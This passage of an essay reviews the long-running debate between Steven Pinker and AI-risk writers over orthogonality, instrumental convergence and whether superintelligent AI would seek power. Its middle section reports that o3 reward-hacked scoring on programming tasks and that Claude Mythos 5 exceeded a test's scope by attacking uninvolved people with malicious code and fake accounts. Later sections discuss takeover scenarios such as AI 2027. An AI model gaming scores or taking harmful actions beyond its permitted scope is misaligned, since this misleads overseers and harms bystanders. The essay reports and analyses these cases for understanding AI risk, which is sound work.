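As a real example of a goal that leaves something out, Russell borrowed the computer scientist Danny Hillis's comparison of the fossil fuel industry to an AI system that maximises profit and ignores the climate. Russell said that people pointed out the danger about a century ago and that the industry outwitted everyone else anyway. The comparison is loose, since the industry also had billions of willing customers, but it does show that noticing an omission isn't always enough to correct it.

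Russell proposed a machine that is uncertain about what people want. It would treat its instructions as evidence of human preferences and ask before doing anything serious, such as draining a wetland. He thought this approach had problems too, because people's preferences change and a machine could satisfy those preferences by changing them. He was fairly hopeful in the 2015 essay, noting that people have left an enormous record of what they do and how they feel about it, and that companies have strong economic reasons to solve the problem.

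### Does the argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reject the standard case for existential risk on different grounds. They reduce it to two premises: the orthogonality thesis, and the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They think both premises are true when read charitably, but that the conclusion doesn't follow because "intelligence" means something different in each.

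Escaping human control would take general intelligence of the kind humans have, but more of it. Müller and Cannon argue that this includes the ability to stand back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis, by contrast, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. A chess program has a lot of instrumental intelligence but has no information about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to start thinking about electricity, money and people. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that could do that would be unable to question its goal.

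Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. The AI-risk writers expect such a machine to reason as Omohundro's chess robot does, and so to resist being turned off and even kill people in order to win. But they don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first kind of reasoning but not the second.

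In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers that the machine could consider all of these thoughts and would reject some of them. Its only standard for judging whether something is "more important" than winning is the number of games of Go it wins. If someone pointed out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, it could agree and carry on, because obeying them is not its goal. Like the chess robot, it would nearly always refuse a new goal. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a paperclip maximiser that changes its goal because a stronger machine threatens to destroy its paperclips.

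He also admits that his reply would fail if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. Even then, people might not be safe, because if morality required maximising pleasure, a machine might have a duty to replace us with matter arranged to feel more pleasure than we do.

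Häggström's reply is convincing for a machine with a fixed and explicit goal, but less so for one whose goals are unclear. He suggests that humans revise their goals partly because they don't know what their final goals are, and a machine trained on human writing might be in a similar position. Müller and Cannon accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant, perhaps even catastrophic, damage.

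Pinker can't make much use of their argument, because he agrees with Hume that reasoning doesn't supply its own goals. He makes the narrower claim that an intelligent machine would understand what people had asked it to do.

### Models that know what people meant

On that claim, AI has developed much as Pinker expected of intelligent systems. In 2020 he complained that digital assistants, when asked for nearby fast-food restaurants other than McDonald's, listed McDonald's restaurants. Current language models rarely make such mistakes and usually interpret vague requests correctly. A model asked to make people happy would not interpret this as a request for microscopic smiley faces.

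But models sometimes act against intentions that they can state. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 had raised its scores on some programming tasks by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the work. After one such case, METR asked o3 ten times whether its solution followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Training that rewards high scores could produce this behaviour, because a score may not reflect how the model obtained it.

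A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking skills of AI models. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the model targeted real people uninvolved in the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI says this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic (2026) reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

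Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

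This isn't a clear case of a machine that understands and doesn't care. If the model thought its targets were simulated people, it made a factual mistake, which is closer to the stupidity Pinker expects engineers to fix. But it could give the right answer when asked, and its mistake removed a reason to stop. Anthropic found both problems when it reviewed several cybersecurity incidents. Its models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task".

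Other tests have gone better. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues checked whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed instance of sabotage.

The July incident also bears on Pinker's premise about designers. AISI was testing a system before trusting it, as he recommends, and has since improved its security and monitoring. But AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out what they can do. The model could reach outsiders because the test gave it internet access.

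## Why did the two sides keep missing each other's arguments?

Pinker made much the same case in his 2014 comment for Edge, the 2015 essay, *Enlightenment Now*, and the 2019 *Tech Prophecy* essay. Each time he accused people who fear AI of reading a dominance drive into the idea of intelligence. Muehlhauser had replied in 2014 that power helps with almost any goal, and in 2020 Pinker answered that argument with his examples of the phone and the bee. But in a June 2022 debate on Aaronson's blog, he returned to his original charge, complaining of people "imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination."

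Pinker can't have repeated himself in 2022 out of ignorance of instrumental convergence, though some readers concluded that he had never heard of it. Russell had explained the idea to him in their podcast, as one commenter noted in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. Pinker had argued against it during that conversation.

Pinker may have missed the AI-risk writers' argument because he treated the fear that an AI would lust for power and the fear that it would be given a silly goal as separate mistakes. He answered the first by tracing the lust for power to evolution. He then turned to what he called the standard scenario, in which someone gives an AI a "preposterously generic single goal" such as curing cancer and theorists fret about the collateral damage. His answer there was that competent engineers wouldn't set such a goal. Instrumental convergence connects the two fears,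 because a machine told to cure cancer might take over the world's computers to do its research, and the silly goal would then be its motive for seeking power. Pinker's answer about engineers still applies to this machine, but his answer about evolution doesn't.

### Conquerors and chimpanzees

Pinker was often replying to the popular version of the fear. Edge had asked for short comments on an essay about Hawking and Musk, not for a review of Omohundro's papers, and the public discussion did rely on comparisons with conquered peoples and extinct animals. But he kept replying to that version after people had shown him a better one.

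The AI-risk writers contributed to the confusion. Russell told Pinker that no serious thinker relied on a will to power, yet Russell himself has compared humans with chimpanzees. Aaronson made the same comparison in June 2022, writing that superintelligent AIs would run rings around people "not exactly as we do around chimpanzees, but not exactly unlike it either."

The comparison with chimpanzees can support either side. Chimpanzees have lost much of their forest to people who wanted timber and farmland and had no particular wish to dominate them. Explained this way, the comparison is a good illustration of instrumental convergence. But when it is reduced to one line, it sounds like a claim that the smarter species always subjugates the other, which Pinker had been attacking since 2014. The AI-risk writers could have prevented the misreading by explaining why the forest was cleared, and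 Pinker could have noticed that the chimpanzees would be no better off if the loggers, like shmoos, had no desire to dominate anyone.

### What counts as intelligence

Russell complained in 2020 that Pinker used "intelligent" to mean behaving sensibly, while Russell used it to mean optimising effectively. Pinker and Aaronson debated the same word in 2022, mainly over whether superintelligence is a coherent idea.

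Pinker argued in June that whether a strategy is smart depends on the goal and the environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected "just better and better gadgets," not superintelligence.

Aaronson admitted he had no definition to offer and gave an example instead. If the computational theory of mind is true, as Pinker believes, then a computer could in principle simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron. If the simulation ran a thousand times faster than the real brain and was given the physics of 1904, it should discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. The real Einstein took about ten years to get from one to the other, and a thousandth of that is under four days. If there were also sped-up copies of von Neumann, Ramanujan and Jane Austen, the original humans would have little left to do except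 understand and carry out what the copies proposed.

Pinker replied that Einstein was often wrong, for instance about quantum physics and world government, and that speeding him up would only produce his mistakes sooner. He also argued that a constant speed-up hardly helps with a search that grows exponentially. Suppose it takes 50 yes-or-no choices to specify a scientific theory, and a computer can check all 2^50 possible theories in a year. A computer a thousand times faster could check theories that take about 60 choices in the same time, since ten more choices multiply the number of theories by 1,024.

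The arithmetic is correct, but Aaronson pointed out in the comments that it doesn't apply to his example. The simulated Einstein has the real one's talent for finding shortcuts, so he wouldn't check theories one by one. Pinker's objection that experiments take time is better. However fast the simulation ran, astronomers would have had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to see whether the Sun bent starlight as general relativity predicts.

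In July the argument turned to IQ. Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin had pointed out that Pinker defends the general factor of intelligence, or *g*, a statistical measure of how strongly people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. She asked why *g* couldn't extend beyond the human range. Pinker compared *g* to a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a powerful engine often has a good sound system too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could use it to design a supervehicle.

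Pinker then explained that by calling superintelligence incoherent he meant that it was not "physically realizable". He accepted that someone could define it, and even recognise it if it appeared. Aaronson called this a big departure from what he had understood Pinker to be saying. He considered a perpetual motion machine a coherent idea, though an impossible one, unlike a square circle. If the question was only what physics allows, he saw no reason to think that human brains were near the limit. They have to fit through the birth canal and run on little energy, and evolution never selected them for algebraic number theory.

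Pinker had weakened his claim here, perhaps without meaning to. "Incoherent" had sounded like an objection that no future machine could overcome, but his objection was now a prediction about engineering. Aaronson also asked whether Pinker expected such machines to be thousands of years away, or thought that a tool that does everything important better than people is still just a tool. These were the right questions for the wider dispute, because a tool of that kind could resist being switched off.

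Yet neither man said much about power. Aaronson supposed that people would go on enjoying their lives unless the AIs wanted to prevent it, and said no more about it. But the argument about gadgets bears directly on the question. Omohundro's chess robot has to understand electricity, money and engineers before it can think of robbing a bank. If intelligence comes only in separate gadgets, no single machine will know enough to make the plan. This is probably Pinker's best reason to dismiss instrumental convergence, but he gives it up whenever he grants his opponents a superhuman robot and asks why it would want to take over.

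### Stories as forecasts

The AI-risk writers told stories such as the paperclip machine to show how a goal could go wrong, but Pinker judged the stories as predictions. In *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), a statement on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that discussions of the AI threat were "unmoored from evolutionary biology", cognitive psychology, real AI and the history of technology. He wrote that the people involved start from a few assumptions and build a long chain of abstract reasoning on them, adding one dubious assumption after another. He saw the same bad habit in parts of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

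This is a good objection to a forecast. If a story has five steps and each is 80 per cent likely given the steps before it, the whole story is about 33 per cent likely. At 50 per cent a step, it is about 3 per cent likely. The objection is weaker against an example of a failure. Engineers crash cars into walls at a set speed and angle to learn what happens to the passengers. Few drivers will have exactly that accident, but the test is still useful if many other accidents would injure passengers in the same way.

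The AI-risk writers seldom said how many other routes led to the same disaster, or how likely they thought any of them was. Bostrom's paperclip machine had been in circulation for 17 years when Russell explained to Pinker that Bostrom did not think it a likely end for humanity. Bostrom meant the story to teach a lesson, but it is not very surprising that people remembered it as a prediction.

Pinker's use of a remark by Russell caused a similar dispute. Russell had said that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges. Pinker quoted this in *Enlightenment Now* to support his view that safety is an ordinary part of engineering. The remark makes more sense as a demand, because Russell was urging AI researchers to make safety part of their field, which he thought they had not yet done. Readers who knew of Russell only from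 Pinker's book would have thought he was a sceptic too.

Émile Torres, who studies existential risk and then published as Phil Torres, wrote a long critique of Pinker's chapter on existential threats in 2018. In the forum discussion *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now*, one reader praised Torres for tracing quotations that Pinker had taken out of context. The same reader found the essay too uncharitable to work as public communication and suggested inviting Pinker onto a podcast, because Pinker was mostly on their side.

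In a harsher article for Salon in January 2019, Torres warned readers not to assume Pinker's scholarship was reliable and suggested that he might have concealed errors on purpose. Pinker defended himself in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), on the biologist Jerry Coyne's blog. Torres's complaint about the bridge remark was fair, but a selective quotation is poor evidence of deliberate concealment. The accusation also led the two to argue about Pinker's honesty when they could have discussed what Russell meant.

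### Tools or agents

Pinker and the AI-risk writers also had different machines in mind. In the June 2022 debate, Pinker asked why anyone would copy human intelligence when they could build the best possible vehicle, translator, dishwasher-emptier or babysitter. He saw no reason to care whether the best driver was also a good babysitter. He described GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that had prompted the debate, as a system for extrapolating text. Nobody used it to answer email or write a legal brief, he thought, because it had no way to represent what people intend.

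Pinker wrongly assumed that customers' demand for particular jobs would lead companies to build a separate machine for each. Developers found that one large model trained on varied text could translate, program and do secretarial work, and that this was cheaper than building a model for each job. People now use the same language model to write email, legal briefs and much else.

Current AI doesn't quite match what the AI-risk writers expected either. Omohundro and Bostrom described an agent that pursues one final goal in every situation. A language model takes on whatever task a user gives it and usually drops the task when the user has finished, much as a tool would. But developers also let models plan and act on their own for hours, and during that time a model is pursuing a goal. Each side can therefore feel vindicated by current systems, depending on whether it looks at how a model gets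 its task or how it carries the task out.

### The exchange with Scott Alexander

The dispute revived on 20 September 2026, when Scott Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had taken part in the 2022 discussions. Pinker declined on 26 September in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that formal debates reward zingers and depend on who is in the audience.

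Pinker stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, "beginning with the AI paperclip maximiser". Repeating his position from the Aaronson debates, he wrote that his opponents treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

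In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October that he didn't need a theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, he wrote, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will pass humans. He wrote that progress will level off eventually, but nobody has a good argument that it will level off just below the human level. He reminded Pinker that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had caught early models failing to add one trophy to two, and that he himself had predicted larger models would stop making such mistakes. GPT-4 could do the sum, and he noted that an internal OpenAI model had recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids.

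Alexander was a little unfair when he said that Pinker seemed to have thought further improvement implausible at every stage. When asked in 2022 whether bigger models would avoid the blunders, Pinker wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it", and he admitted that neural networks had already refuted his intuitions. In February 2023 he told the Harvard Gazette that he doubted ChatGPT would improve exponentially, which leaves room for a lot of improvement. But he guessed too low both times, and he used those guesses to reassure people.

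Alexander also argued that something like *g* exists outside humans. Researchers have found it in rats and primates, and AI models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training. Pinker's comparison with cars is a reasonable reply. Later models had more computing power and more data, which could improve many separate skills at once, just as a bigger budget buys both a better engine and a better sound system. But even if the skills come from separate mechanisms, a model that is good at planning, programming and persuasion could still carry out a dangerous plan.

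Even a more capable model needs a reason to seek power, and on this point Pinker chose a better target than he had before. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) opened his long reply of 23 November with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. An AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people have become "too much of an impediment". It kills them because they are in the way, the reason Muehlhauser gave in 2014, and not because it has an alpha-male psychology.

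Pinker insisted that this was more than a thought experiment, since Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. He's right to hold *AI 2027* to the standard of a forecast, because its authors offered it as one. But he was careless about the date. He wrote that the authors' most likely year was 2027, then about six weeks away, as if they expected the end then, even though the AI kills people in mid-2030 in the passage he had just quoted.

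*Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) is a satirical verdict on the two letters, written in Rand's voice. In this account, Alexander argues that a machine can end up with goals its builders never intended, and Pinker dismisses Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points". Pinker is also reassured that AI runs on chips and electricity that people supply, but Alexander expects people to hand over control anyway.

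If Robbins has summarised Pinker and Alexander fairly, this disagreement is more useful than the one about alpha males. A machine that depends on people, like Bostrom's pi calculator, has reason to cooperate only until it can do without them. The AI in *AI 2027* builds its factories and solar panels before it attacks. So Pinker's point explains why a takeover would be hard at first, and Alexander has to explain why people would keep helping the machine become independent of them.

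Both men also made the exchange more personal than it needed to be. Alexander called Pinker's public writing on AI dishonourable and said he would enjoy watching him squirm on a stage. He had accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that people fear AI only because they are male. Pinker protested that he attacks ideas and not people, and he had never insulted Alexander by name. But he had commented on the people who hold an idea when he joked in 2015 about AI developing "along female lines", and again in his 2023 statement, which criticised the habits and overlapping membership of a whole community.

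Since 2022 Pinker has changed opponents but barely changed his view of intelligence, which he restated to Alexander. The AI-risk side now has different evidence. Alexander could argue from several generations of working models, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky had to imagine one, and he has given probabilities that critics can attack. Robbins thought Pinker and Alexander agreed that AI is dangerous and needs regulation but not a ban, although she also reported that Alexander would want a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fell short.

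On 27 November, four days after Pinker's essay, Shermer (2026) was still publicly asking whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power. He raised the question in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, while introducing a podcast interview with Pinker. Pinker and Muehlhauser had both answered no in November 2014.
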